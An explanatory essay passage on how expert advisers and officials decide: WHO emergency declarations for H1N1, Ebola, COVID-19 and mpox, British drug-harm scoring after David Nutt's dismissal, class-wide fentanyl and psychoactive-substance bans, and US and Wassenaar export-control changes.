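If a committee does not mention a criterion, it may have thought the criterion was unmet, or so obviously met that nobody wrote it down. The published statements do not record who argued for what. Pielke notes in *WHO Declarations of Public Health Emergencies Need to Better Use Expert Advice* that outsiders do not know whether the committee votes formally. Members must not take instructions from governments, but nobody can tell from the statements whether they comply.

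Officials may also have reasons they would rather not publish. WHO announced the West African Ebola outbreak in March 2014 but did not convene a committee until August. In 2015 the Associated Press obtained internal emails from those months, in which senior staff worried that a declaration could anger the affected countries, harm their economies or interfere with the Hajj. A study of committee statements could not have found these concerns, because there was no committee yet. It also cannot cover events for which the Director-General never convened one, such as the cholera epidemic that began in Haiti in 2010.

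Mullen and colleagues left out the press conferences that followed most meetings because what came out there depended on journalists' questions. They wanted each official statement to list the criteria one by one, with the evidence for each. They also wanted committees to include experts in global health law, which none had done. Such statements would make inconsistencies easier to spot, although a committee could still write acceptable reasons for a decision it had made on other grounds.

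### H1N1: accusations of a false alarm

The WHO made its first declaration quickly. In April 2009, Mexico was investigating hundreds of cases of severe pneumonia, and laboratories had confirmed a new H1N1 influenza virus in 18 patients there and seven in the United States. The committee met by teleconference on 25 April, within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. The Director-General, Margaret Chan, declared an emergency the same day. *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* records that the committee also asked countries to look harder for unusual outbreaks of flu-like illness.

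On 11 June, with nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries, Chan announced a pandemic. This was a separate decision under WHO's six-phase influenza plan, and it had more effect on spending. Several European governments had signed contracts with vaccine makers that took effect once WHO declared phase 6. But the phases measured how widely a virus had spread, not how ill it made people, so they were a poor proxy for danger. Most patients recovered without treatment, and governments ended up with large stocks of vaccine they did not need.

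Critics suspected that the drug industry had influenced WHO. In June 2010 the medical journal BMJ reported that experts who had helped write WHO's 2004 guidance on flu drugs had taken money from the companies that made them. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused WHO of exaggerating the danger and wasting public money. Others noticed that in May 2009 WHO had removed a phrase about enormous numbers of deaths from a web page describing pandemics, and suspected that it had changed the definition to fit the virus. WHO added to the suspicion by keeping the committee members' names secret until the emergency ended on 10 August 2010, which it said was to protect them from pressure. When it published the names, several members turned out to have declared links with drug companies.

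An official review committee, chaired by the American physician Harvey Fineberg, reported in May 2011. It found no evidence of wrongdoing, and no sign that companies had influenced WHO's decisions or tried to. But it criticised WHO for keeping the names secret for so long, for weak procedures on conflicts of interest, and for describing pandemics inconsistently. It also wanted WHO to measure severity as well as spread.

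WHO had convened the review itself, so critics had some reason to want a more independent one. But while the critics had shown that companies had a motive and a way to exert influence, they had not shown that companies had changed a decision. The April declaration is easy to defend on the evidence of the time, since a new virus had appeared in two countries and nobody knew how deadly it was. It may not even have been a false alarm. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but researchers later estimated that the virus killed around 280,000 people in its first year. An ordinary flu season can kill as many, but the people who died of H1N1 were much younger.

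### Ebola in Congo: four meetings

The tenth Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo began in August 2018 in the east of the country, where armed groups were fighting. An experimental vaccine was available and worked well, but violence and distrust kept health workers from many of the people who needed it.

| Meeting | Confirmed and probable cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2018 | Just over 200 | Not an emergency |
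| 12 April 2019 | About 1,200 | Not an emergency |
| 14 June 2019 | Over 2,100 | Not an emergency |
| 17 July 2019 | 2,512 | Emergency declared |

At its first two meetings, the committee thought the disease might spread to neighbouring countries but probably no further. The definition makes no such distinction, so spread to a neighbouring country counts as international. By the June meeting, two people had died of Ebola in Uganda. Mullen and colleagues show that the committee now called the outbreak extraordinary, acknowledged international spread and asked the world to "step up funding and support". But it concluded that the outbreak did not meet all three criteria.

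At the press conference, the committee's acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, said that a declaration would bring little benefit and might do a lot of harm. This reason was clearer than any in the statement, but it concerned whether to declare an emergency rather than whether the outbreak met the definition of one. The Lancet's *The politics of PHEIC* (2019) reported that the decision surprised most people. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, accepted the advice but still called the outbreak an emergency, which was awkward because only he had the power to declare one. Critics quoted in *WHO under pressure over Ebola response* wanted the official status to spur other countries to act.

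In July a man travelled by bus from Beni, the centre of the outbreak, to Goma, a city on the Rwandan border with an international airport. Health workers diagnosed him within an hour of his arrival at a clinic, and he later died. The committee met again and recommended a declaration. WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2019) mentions several concerns besides Goma, including renewed spread in Beni, the murder of two health workers, and the world's failure to provide enough money and staff. WHO still rated the global risk as low.

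The facts had not changed as much as the decision. Ebola had already crossed a border by the June meeting, and nobody had yet caught it from the man in Goma. The committee reasoned that a coordinated international response was required and "thus" that the conditions for an emergency had been met, but it had already called for more international support a month earlier. The lack of money seems to have strongly influenced the decision. Congo's health ministry said it hoped the decision was not the result of pressure from groups that wanted to raise funds.

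### COVID-19: a divided committee

On the evening of the first coronavirus meeting, news came that China was sealing off Wuhan, and Tedros asked the committee to meet again the next day. By then China had 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths. According to WHO (2020), the members heard that the virus had passed through four generations of patients in Wuhan and two elsewhere in China, and that a quarter of confirmed cases were severe. They also heard an early estimate, which suggested that each patient infected between 1.4 and 2.5 others, enough for the outbreak to grow until something slowed it.

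The members were still almost evenly split, according to Mullen and colleagues. Several thought it was too early to declare an emergency, "given its restrictive and binary nature", and the committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. At the same meeting, the committee advised every country to prepare for cases and proposed an international mission to China. Members who recommended these steps presumably believed that the outbreak at least potentially required a coordinated response.

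When the committee met on 30 January, China had 7,711 confirmed cases, almost 14 times as many as a week earlier, and 170 deaths. Another 18 countries had 83 cases between them, and the virus had spread from person to person in three of those countries. Part of the rise in cases came from more testing, but the spread outside China was new and important evidence. This time the committee recommended a declaration, and Tedros made it that day.

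WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency* (2020) praises China's "commitment to transparency" and presents the declaration as a sign of support for the country. But recordings that the Associated Press published in June 2020 show WHO officials complaining privately in early January that China was slow to share data. WHO depended on China's goodwill for information, so the statement is a poor guide to what WHO thought, though its politeness doesn't prove that China delayed the declaration.

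Declaring the emergency a week earlier would have helped only if governments had responded. An independent panel that WHO set up at its members' request concluded in 2021 that the committee could have recommended a declaration on 22 January. It also called February 2020 a lost month, because most governments waited to see what would happen even after the declaration. Jee, one of the committee's 15 members, explains in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (2020) that one aim of the declaration was to alert countries with weak health systems so that they could prepare quickly. But many richer countries were slow to prepare. Some reacted more strongly on 11 March, when Tedros called COVID-19 a pandemic, although the word then had no legal effect under the Regulations.

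### Why governments and committees hesitate

A government that reports an outbreak may receive money, vaccines and expert help, but it may also lose trade and tourists. By one common estimate, Peru lost about $770 million after it reported cholera in 1991.

Suppose a government expects a report to cost it 100 million in lost business and bring 20 million in aid. Reporting then costs 80 million overall. If it stays silent, the outbreak may die out unnoticed, but if the news gets out later the government will face a larger epidemic and angrier neighbours, at a cost of 200 million. Let *q* be the probability that the news gets out. Silence is cheaper for the government when

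*q* × 200 million < 80 million,

or when *q* is below 40%. The harm to other countries does not appear in this calculation, so the government may choose silence even if silence would cost its neighbours billions.

WHO's right to use unofficial sources raises *q*. More aid, or fewer trade bans, would reduce what a country loses by reporting. The Regulations are weakest at limiting bans. A country that goes beyond WHO's advice and significantly disrupts travel or trade must explain its scientific reasons within 48 hours, but WHO can only ask it to reconsider. During the West African Ebola epidemic, nearly a quarter of WHO's members imposed measures that WHO had not recommended. On 30 January 2020 the committee advised against travel restrictions, and the next day the United States announced that it would bar most foreign travellers who had recently been in China. In November 2021 South African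 scientists promptly reported a new coronavirus variant, omicron, and dozens of countries stopped flights from southern Africa within days. A health minister elsewhere could easily conclude that reporting an outbreak promptly would do their own country more harm than good.

Committee members know about these bans, and they have serious reasons for caution. Bans can make an epidemic worse. In West Africa, many airlines cancelled flights, which made it harder to bring in health workers and supplies. The July 2019 statement on Ebola warned that closed borders push travellers onto unmonitored paths, where nobody checks them for fever. In the glue example, a restriction did harm only if the glue was safe, but a travel ban may do the most harm when the outbreak is real. Declarations may also lose their effect if the WHO makes them too often. Congo's ninth Ebola outbreak ended in July 2018 after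 54 cases, without a declaration, so the committee's restraint looks right in that case.

Some of WHO's advisers defended the June 2019 decision on Ebola. Johan Giesecke, a Swedish epidemiologist, wrote to The Lancet on behalf of an advisory group on infectious hazards to clarify what a declaration is for, in a letter excerpted in KFF's *Opinion Piece Clarifies Role Of Public Health Emergency Of International Concern Designation*. A declaration does not measure how much people are suffering, and the Regulations do not make it a way to raise money. Donors could fund the response without one.

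The law also gives more support to caution about declaring an emergency than Mullen and colleagues acknowledge. Article 12 requires the Director-General to consider the risk of interference with international traffic, which can reasonably include the bans that a declaration might provoke. But it gives this task to the Director-General, not the committee, whose job is to say whether the event is an emergency. When the committee withholds that judgement because it fears the consequences, it takes over part of the Director-General's decision, and outsiders cannot tell whether the experts think the disease is under control or fear what other governments will do. The committee could have told Tedros plainly whether the event met the three criteria, and he could then have explained publicly why he was or wasn't declaring an emergency.

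Events after July 2019 don't settle whether the committee's fears were justified. Within a week of the declaration, the World Bank announced up to $300 million for the Ebola response. Saudi Arabia stopped issuing visas to Congolese pilgrims, and on 1 August Rwanda closed its border with Goma for several hours. Both the money and the restrictions had been predicted, though the restrictions seem modest compared with those of 2014. But Ebola had just reached Goma, which has an international airport, and that might have prompted both without any declaration.

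An intermediate alert, which both coronavirus statements proposed, would let a committee warn other countries before it was sure. WHO's members instead added a higher level, for pandemics, when they amended the Regulations in 2024. An intermediate alert would help only if governments responded by preparing, and nothing in the Regulations would stop them from closing their borders instead.

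## 2009 to 2025: ranking drug harms and banning whole classes

Britain's official experts on drugs were more outspoken than the WHO's emergency committees. In October 2009 a minister dismissed their chairman, David Nutt, for publicly criticising government decisions that went against their advice.

### The dismissal of David Nutt

British law puts illegal drugs in Class A, B or C, and the class determines the maximum prison sentence. Under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, the Home Secretary must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, a body of about 30 scientists, doctors and other specialists, before changing a drug's class. The council only assesses the drug, and the Home Secretary may reject its advice.

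In 2008 the council recommended leaving cannabis in Class C, where it had been since 2004. The Home Secretary, Jacqui Smith, was worried about stronger varieties and their uncertain effect on mental health, so she moved it to Class B from January 2009. This raised the maximum sentence for possession from two years to five. In February 2009 the council recommended moving ecstasy (MDMA) from Class A to Class B, but Smith refused. She also reprimanded Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, for an article that compared the risks of ecstasy with those of horse riding.

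In a lecture that July, Nutt said that smoking cannabis created only a "relatively small risk" of psychotic illness, Corbyn reported in *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary* (2009). The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, which had invited Nutt to speak, published an edited version of the lecture in late October, according to Garside's *Open letter to the Home Secretary*. The next day, Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, asked Nutt to resign because he had "lost confidence" in Nutt's ability to give impartial advice, Laurance reported in *Sacked* (2009).

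Johnson argued that nobody can advise a government and campaign against its policy at the same time. His argument has some merit, because a minister has to answer to voters for the message people might take from putting a drug in a lower class. But Nutt had mostly been comparing the harms of different drugs, which was the council's job.

Two council members resigned in protest within days. One, the chemist Les King, wanted the council to be truly independent of politicians, according to the Media Awareness Project's *Scientists Quit Government Drugs Body Over David Nutt Sacking*. A parliamentary committee published letters from both sides and expected them to inform new principles on scientific advice, according to the UK Parliament's *Home Secretary responds to MPs on sacking of Professor Nutt* (2009).

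The government issued those principles in March 2010. They gave advisers more freedom to speak and publish, as long as advisers made clear whom they were speaking for. Ministers should not prejudge advice and should normally explain in public why they have rejected it, but the decision remains theirs. Neither side should undermine "mutual trust", a phrase vague enough to justify another dismissal. In 2011 Parliament dropped the requirement that the council include members from particular professions, such as medicine and chemistry.

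### Scoring twenty drugs

After the dismissal, Nutt set up a rival body, the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs. In June 2010 its members and two outside specialists spent a day scoring 20 drugs on 16 kinds of harm. *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) describes the method. The official council had drawn up this list of harms the year before. Nine are harms to users, such as death, dependence and lost relationships, and seven are harms to others, such as crime, injury and economic cost.

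On each criterion, the panel gave 100 points to the most harmful drug and scored the others in proportion, so a drug with 50 points did half as much harm. These scores could not simply be added up, because the worst drug for the environment may matter much less than the worst drug for crime. The panel therefore weighted the criteria. For each pair, members compared the step from no harm to 100 points on one criterion with the same step on the other, and asked how big the difference was and how much they cared about it. They then scaled the weights to add up to 100. If *w* is the weight of a criterion and *s* a drug's score on it, the drug's total is

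*H* = sum of (*w* × *s* / 100) over all 16 criteria.

Heroin scored 100 for direct deaths, which depend on how close a usual dose is to a lethal one, and 100 for indirect deaths, such as those from infections and accidents. The panel judged that direct deaths mattered 80% as much as indirect ones, and after scaling the two weights were 5.1 and 6.4. Heroin therefore got 5.1 + 6.4 = 11.5 points from these two criteria, and the other 14 criteria brought its total to 55. A drug that scored 50 on both would have got 5.75 points from them.

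| Drug | Total harm score | British class in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 72 | Legal |
| Heroin | 55 | A |
| Crack cocaine | 54 | A |
| Methamphetamine | 33 | A |
| Tobacco | 26 | Legal |
| Cannabis | 20 | B |
| Benzodiazepines | 15 | C |
| Ecstasy | 9 | A |
| LSD | 7 | A |

The correlation between the scores and the legal classes was 0.04, which means there was effectively no relation between them.

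An obvious objection is that the weights are value judgements. Nutt and colleagues agreed, and added that no objective data could validate them. Their reply was that the ranking hardly depends on them. Alcohol got 57% of the available points for harm to users and 85% of those for harm to others, while crack got 80% and 31%. If *u* is the share of the total weight that goes to harm to users, the two drugs tie when

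57*u* + 85(1 − *u*) = 80*u* + 31(1 − *u*),

which gives a *u* of about 0.7. The panel had used 0.46, so someone would have to care much more about users, relative to everyone else, to put crack first.

This reply leaves out the number of users. The four criteria with the most weight were economic cost, injury, crime and harm to families, which together accounted for 43 of the 100 points. These harms grow with the number of people who take a drug, and far more people in Britain drink than use heroin. On harm to users alone, crack, heroin and methamphetamine all scored above alcohol.

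The law also affects the scores. A banned drug may score low because the ban keeps people away from it, or high because the ban makes it expensive and users steal to pay for it. Nutt and colleagues accepted that they had not scored benefits, and that an ideal model would separate the harms of a drug from those of its control. Not separating them seems a more serious problem than the weights, because the ranking estimates how much harm each drug did under the laws of 2010, while a minister choosing a class needs to know how a change in the law would affect that harm.

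Still, with this method critics can see which number to dispute, as they could with the Stanford study of computer exports. The American statute lists eight factors without weights, so it gives them no such number.

### Why named lists fell behind

A panel can only score drugs that somebody has studied. By 2010, shops and websites were selling "legal highs", new drugs that were not yet on any list. Britain banned one of the most popular, mephedrone, in April 2010, and sellers moved on to others. Laboratories in Europe reported 101 new drugs in 2014, about two a week. By 2026 the United Nations had counted 1,446 new drugs since 2008, according to *Genotoxic Potential of Metodesnitazene and Etodesnitazene*.

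In the United States the most dangerous new drugs were variants of fentanyl, a painkiller 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine. The DEA used its temporary scheduling power to control them one at a time. The agency complained in the Federal Register (2017) that foreign manufacturers altered the molecule each time. By February 2018 it had listed 17 variants this way. While reviewing them it collected information on at least 492 deaths, according to the DEA's *Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). The agency had to consider how people were abusing a drug before it could list it, so it always acted after people had been harmed.

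The 1986 rule on analogues let prosecutors act against unlisted variants of controlled drugs, but they had to prove the similarity again in each case. Expert witnesses were expensive, and two juries could disagree about the same substance.

### Two ways to define a class

Britain and the United States each banned a whole class of drugs, but Britain defined its class by the drugs' effects and the United States by their chemical structure.

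The Psychoactive Substances Act came into force on 26 May 2016. It bans producing or supplying, for human consumption, anything that can affect the mind, unless the law exempts it. Prosecutors do not have to show that a substance is harmful. Alcohol, nicotine, medicines and food are exempt, and so is caffeine, which Grinspoon had mentioned in the MDMA case. Possession for personal use is legal except in prison.

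Critics doubted that anyone could prove a drug affects the mind without testing it on people. But the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) reports that by late 2018 courts had rejected every challenge, including two about nitrous oxide (laughing gas).

On 6 February 2018 the DEA temporarily put "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I. The order covered any unlisted substance that a chemist could derive from fentanyl through one or more of five kinds of change, such as replacing a particular ring of atoms or attaching a small group to it. Even five options for each kind of change would allow 5^5, or 3,125, combinations. Britain had already been controlling fentanyl variants as a class since 1986.

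The DEA reasoned that molecules with similar structures usually have similar effects. It knew of exceptions, because in 1985 it had temporarily listed two fentanyl variants, then released them the next year when they turned out to have no potential for abuse. GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) reports health officials' view that a definition which also required opioid activity would catch fewer harmless substances. Congress had written a similar definition for synthetic cannabis in 2012. The DEA objected that nobody would know whether a new substance was illegal until a laboratory had tested it. Both sides were right, and the choice depends on whether banning harmless molecules does more damage than leaving the law uncertain.

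### Temporary control for seven years

The 2018 order could last at most three years unless the health department completed a full eight-factor evaluation. By March 2021 the department had analysed 15 members of the class and found that all were active opioids with a high potential for abuse. This is weaker support for the DEA's reasoning than it appears, because the DEA had found these substances through forensic laboratories, and traffickers have little reason to sell drugs that don't work. The 15 were therefore a poor guide to thousands of molecules that nobody had sold.

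In December 2021 the Food and Drug Administration concluded that it could not make a finding for the class as a whole. FDA's *The Overdose Crisis* (2021) explains that the agency had data on the effects and harms of fewer than 30 members of the class, and that some of those tested lacked the expected opioid activity.

So the evidence standard worked as designed and stopped the agencies from making the listing permanent. The US Congress bypassed this standard by repeatedly extending the temporary order. On 16 July 2025 the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) became law and made the control permanent, with the same five-part definition. The DEA may publish a list of the substances it covers, but a substance that fits the definition is illegal even if it isn't on the list.

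Officials had wanted a quick way to remove harmless members of the class from control, and in 2019 a group of agencies proposed that the health department consider only four of the eight factors in such cases. The Act contains no such provision, as the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) notes, so a harmless variant has to go through the ordinary procedure. A molecule may therefore get its first full evaluation only when somebody asks for its removal. The Act also applies mandatory minimum sentences to some offences. Civil rights groups had warned that people could go to prison over substances with no harmful effect.

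### Useful drugs in the class

Some relatives of fentanyl are valuable medicines. The DEA has listed by name 31 variants that would otherwise fall into the class, and five of these are in Schedule II because they have medical uses, including remifentanil, which controls pain during surgery. Medically useful drugs are probably rarer in the rest of the class, since officials name a substance partly because doctors already use it. But researchers also hope to find antidotes for overdoses among such molecules, and a class-wide ban makes that research harder.

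In his 2015 article *Illegal Drugs Laws*, Nutt gave two British examples of research that class bans had stopped. One project was developing variants of MDMA to treat the involuntary movements of Parkinson's disease. When shops began selling similar drugs, the government banned a group that included the researchers' compounds, and some of the laboratories could not afford the licences. A ban on hundreds of relatives of ketamine similarly ended work on safer treatments for pain and depression. Nutt was involved in the MDMA project and had a stake in the argument, but others could check the cost of the licences.

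The DEA says class control has had minimal effect on research, citing the 36 researchers who had registered to study fentanyl-related substances by November 2024. It had also approved all 28 who had applied by early 2021, typically in about two months. But the approval figures don't count researchers who never applied. Applicants also need permission from their state and university, and the whole process can take more than a year.

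The 2025 Act makes the federal step easier. Researchers with federal funding or an FDA-approved study can start 30 days after notifying the DEA if they already hold a Schedule I or II registration, and the DEA must answer others within 45 days.

### What changed after the British ban

The clearest effect of the British Act was on shops. Police forces identified 332 retailers that had closed or stopped selling the new drugs. Of 104 British websites that had sold them, 85 had closed, dropped the drugs or moved abroad by the time the ban began. Only three of the other 19 were still active in August 2017.

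In a household survey, the estimated number of adults under 60 who had used a new drug in the past year fell from 244,000 in 2015/16 to 143,000 in 2016/17. Reported use of other illegal drugs did not fall, so the change was probably not part of a general decline in drug use. But the survey leaves out prisoners and most homeless people, who were among the heaviest users of synthetic cannabis. The problem continued or got worse in prisons. Street dealers took over some of the trade, and the drugs became stronger, though that was also happening in other countries.

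The Home Office was assessing its own law, but it acknowledged the limits of its data. The Act applied to the whole country at once, so no region could serve as a comparison. In December 2016 the government also moved a large group of synthetic cannabis drugs to the stricter 1971 Act, and nobody can fully separate the effects of the two changes.

Before-and-after data are most convincing when the effect is immediate and little else could explain it. Hundreds of shops changed what they sold around the date Parliament had set for the ban, so the law was almost certainly the reason. Deaths have many more causes, and after the ban, deaths involving these drugs fell in England and Wales but rose sharply in Scotland, where the same law applied.

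The Act was also supposed to end the "cat and mouse" game of inventing new drugs. British laboratories identified eight new drugs in the year before the ban and eight in a year that fell mostly after it. In Europe the count fell from 98 in 2015 to 51 in 2017. The British and European figures use different definitions and the British numbers are small, but they give no sign that the Act stopped new drugs from appearing.

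Use of nitrous oxide hardly changed either. In 2023 the government made it a Class C drug, against the advisory council's recommendation.

### What changed after the American ban

In 2016 and 2017, American law enforcement agencies reported 7,058 encounters with fentanyl variants that were not listed by name. In 2018 and 2019 they reported only 787, a fall of 89%. However, the DEA had listed 11 variants by name shortly before it banned the class, and the later figure leaves out 5,065 encounters with those 11. Adding them back gives 5,852, a fall of only about 17%, so most of the apparent drop came from counting those variants separately. GAO did not try to determine what caused the fall.

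Some people also used overdose deaths to judge the order. At a hearing of the US House of Representatives (2021), a speaker pointed out that fentanyl-related deaths had kept rising despite the order. But most of these deaths probably involved fentanyl itself, which was already illegal without a prescription. Deaths from synthetic opioids fell by about a third in 2024 under the same order, so people could use the death figures to argue for or against it, depending on the years they chose.

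Courts sentenced only three people for trafficking fentanyl-related substances in 2019 and 2020, compared with 1,918 for fentanyl, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)*. The ban may have deterred traffickers, but the number could also be low because they had little reason to bother with variants when they could sell fentanyl.

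China banned its own, slightly broader class of fentanyl variants in May 2019. American border officers seized fentanyl or its variants from China 352 times in fiscal 2018, but only 10 times in the first ten months of fiscal 2020. Over the same period, seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669. Manufacturers may have moved, but seizures from China had been falling for 16 months before the ban took effect. Some manufacturers may have stopped early because they knew the ban was coming, and American officers had also become better at finding packages.

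### The move to nitazenes

A ban defined by chemical structure cannot cover a drug with a different structure. Nitazenes, for example, are opioids chemically unrelated to fentanyl, though some are stronger. The Swiss company CIBA first made them in the 1950s, but they never became medicines. The first to spread widely, isotonitazene, appeared in Europe and North America in 2019, according to *Nitazenes*, a 2025 review.

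Several researchers link the emergence of new opioids to the fentanyl bans. *In vitro structure–activity relationships and forensic case series* describes opioids with diverse structures as emerging "in response to" the American and Chinese controls. *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)*, an Australian study, more cautiously says the bans are "associated with" their arrival. The explanation is plausible because China was a major source of fentanyl variants, and the bans gave its chemists a reason to make something else.

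The timing suggests, but does not prove, that China's ban on fentanyl variants led manufacturers to switch to nitazenes. Isotonitazene had reached Europe by April 2019, a month before the ban took effect, although China had promised the ban the previous December. Evidence that particular manufacturers switched products after the announcement would make the case much stronger. Even then, the bans might have saved lives overall if the nitazenes killed fewer people than the missing fentanyl variants would have, but nobody can observe how many people those variants would have killed.

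A definition based on effect would have covered both families. In 2019 some members of Congress proposed listing every substance that activates the main opioid receptor in the brain, but the bill did not pass. Such a law would be harder to evade, though the DEA's objection about untested molecules would also apply.

Two nitazenes have been under international control since 1961, and the United Nations has recently listed more by name. In 2025 Britain and China banned nitazenes as a class. By February 2026 countries had reported 34 variants, according to *Price of Nitazenes for Sale on Cryptomarkets and Surface Web Shops*. Another 2026 study, *Collaborative harm reduction efforts lead to the first detection of 5-cyano isotodesnitazene*, describes a variant whose makers replaced the nitro group that gives the family its name.

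## 2018 to 2026: changes to export lists and health emergency rules

Lawmakers banned whole classes of drugs because chemists were inventing new ones faster than officials could list them. In 2018 the US Congress feared that new technologies would likewise reach foreign armies before anyone had put them on an export control list. From 2022 Russia vetoed additions to the Wassenaar export control lists, and other governments had to find a way to bypass the veto. WHO's members spent the same years rewriting their health emergency rules, because many blamed the old rules for the slow response to COVID-19.

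### The search for emerging technologies

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018. Presidents had used emergency powers to keep dual-use controls going since an earlier statute lapsed in 2001. Section 1758 of the Act orders several departments to keep looking for dangers that are not yet on any list, by identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The Commerce Department used the Act against particular AI models in 2026.

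Congress defined neither term. Officials generally took an emerging technology to be a new one, such as quantum computing, and a foundational one to be a mature one that many other products depend on, such as equipment for making ordinary computer chips. Before they list a technology, they must invite public comment and consider three things:

- how far other countries have developed it;
- what a control would do to its development in the United States;
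- whether a control would really slow its spread abroad.

The second point concerns *C*, the harm done by a needless restriction. In the MDMA case, an appeals court let the DEA leave lost research out of its calculation, but the 2018 Act requires export officials to consider it.

Once officials have identified a technology, exporters need a licence to send it to any country under an American arms embargo, including China, and officials may require licences for other countries too. The State Department must then propose the control to the relevant international group. If the group has not adopted the control after three years, American officials decide whether the United States should keep it on its own.

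In November 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on 14 broad fields, including biotechnology, robotics and AI. The AI entry covered whole areas of research, such as computer vision and speech processing, that ordinary phones also use. The bureau received more than 200 comments, and many companies and universities asked for much narrower definitions. American law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so a university might have needed licences to share such technology with its own foreign students.

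The bureau then listed very few technologies on its own initiative. In January 2020 it controlled a type of software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite images, but it used an older power to impose temporary controls rather than section 1758. By October 2020 it counted 37 controls on emerging technologies. Most came from changes that international groups had already agreed, and 24 covered ingredients for chemical weapons. It did not ask for comments on foundational technologies until August 2020. In June 2021 staff of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, complained that the department had not done what the Act required.

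Both emerging and foundational technologies were hard to list. Nobody knew which version of an emerging technology would matter to an army, so officials struggled to describe it precisely enough for a customs officer to recognise. Foundational technologies were easy to describe, but factories in several countries already made them, so an American control would mostly move sales to foreign competitors. The Act also set no deadline for listing them. In May 2022 the bureau stopped sorting technologies into the two groups because arguments over the label were delaying the controls.

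Congress had wanted officials to find dangerous technologies before anyone else did, but they mostly copied entries that other governments had already accepted. The list's shortness alone doesn't prove that they failed, since some of the 14 fields may have contained nothing worth controlling.

### Russia's veto and the way round it

That dependence on international agreement became a serious weakness after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Wassenaar members kept discussing new entries, but they could not adopt any without Russia's agreement. According to *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Russia vetoed several additions, although members still agreed on small updates. The other members had no practical way to remove Russia, because that also required consensus.

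Governments could still add the blocked items to their national lists. Like-minded ones coordinated the wording privately, then adopted nearly identical entries one after another.

| In force | Who | Legal route |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Spain | National list |
| March 2024 | France | National list |
| April 2024 | United Kingdom | National list |
| July 2024 | Canada | National list |
| September 2024 | United States | National list, by a rule that took effect before comments closed |
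| November 2025 | All 27 EU members | Common EU list, which the European Commission amended on 8 September |

The EU's additions covered quantum computers and the cryogenic equipment they need, machines and materials for making advanced chips, and some advanced computing circuits. They also covered high-temperature coatings, metal 3D printers, and machines that make peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Not every country adopted every item, and France's 2024 order covered only quantum and chip technology.

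The entry for quantum computers is based on the number of working qubits, the basic units of such a machine, and the error rate of operations on two qubits. A computer with 34 to 99 qubits needs a licence if its error rate is 1 in 10,000 or lower, and one with 100 to 199 needs a licence at 1 in 1,000 or lower. The error-rate limit continues to rise for larger machines, and from 2,000 qubits every machine needs a licence whatever its error rate. The two measures together are a better guide to a machine's capability than size alone, because a large machine that constantly makes mistakes can do little useful work.

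New Scientist reported in July 2024 that governments had imposed identical limits on quantum computers while refusing to give the scientific reasons for them. Quantum start-ups therefore could not check the reasoning behind the limits, as computer makers could with the Stanford study's thresholds.

The American rule gave other governments a reason to adopt the entries. Exporters could send a controlled item without a licence to any country that the United States judged to have an equivalent control on it, which made it easier for companies in that country to buy American equipment.

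The EU's route was less straightforward. EU law lets the Commission update the common list with a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within two months. This power is meant for commitments that members have accepted in bodies such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had not adopted these entries. The Commission relied instead on the commitments that EU governments had made to the controls anyway. A lawyer could reasonably question whether the power covers such commitments, but neither Parliament nor the governments objected, and the change took effect on 15 November 2025.

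The EU's common controls came two and a half years after Spain's, so the workaround was slower than the old process at its best, which took about a year by Evans's estimate. It was still much faster than waiting for Russia to change its mind, and any single government could act as soon as its own law allowed.

In the meantime, exporters faced different rules in different countries. Most dual-use goods move freely inside the EU, so between 2023 and 2025 a buyer could try to order an item from a member state that had not yet listed it. EU law let governments apply one another's national lists in particular cases, but only if officials noticed the sale and told the exporter. The common list removed these differences inside the EU, but differences remained between the EU and Wassenaar members that had not adopted the entries.

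The loss of legitimacy is harder to measure. A government that refused a sale under the Wassenaar list could tell the buyer that 41 others, including Russia, had accepted the entry. A list drawn up by one political camp looks more like CoCom's, and countries outside the camp have less reason to respect it. However, European lawmakers had a chance to reject the new controls, which they never had with a Wassenaar plenary. SIPRI found that states increasingly acted alone or in smaller groups during 2025, but that nobody had made a serious effort to dismantle the existing export control bodies. Governments evidently still find the Arrangement useful for drafting controls, even when they have to adopt them elsewhere.

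### Mpox: the Director-General overrules the committee

WHO's Director-General can declare an emergency even if the committee objects, so WHO did not need a workaround of this kind. Tedros first declared one despite the committee's objections in July 2022, for mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox.

Mpox had long circulated in parts of Africa, but in May 2022 it began to spread between people in Europe and the Americas. When the Emergency Committee first met, on 23 June, about 3,000 people in 47 countries had caught it. The members noted that few patients were seriously ill and, though they disagreed, advised against a declaration. By the second meeting, on 21 July, there had been more than 16,000 cases in about 75 countries and territories, with five deaths. Nine members still opposed a declaration and six supported one, but Tedros declared an emergency two days later.

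Members who opposed declaring an emergency pointed out that almost all the patients were men who had sex with men, that the disease was seldom severe, and that a declaration might stigmatise those men. The minority who supported a declaration replied that cases were rising in countries that had never had an outbreak, and that the virus was spreading in a way doctors did not yet understand. The minority had the better case under the legal definition, which does not require a disease to be severe or to threaten the general population. The fear of stigma was a reasonable consideration in deciding whether to declare an emergency and how to talk about it, but it did not affect whether the event met the criteria.

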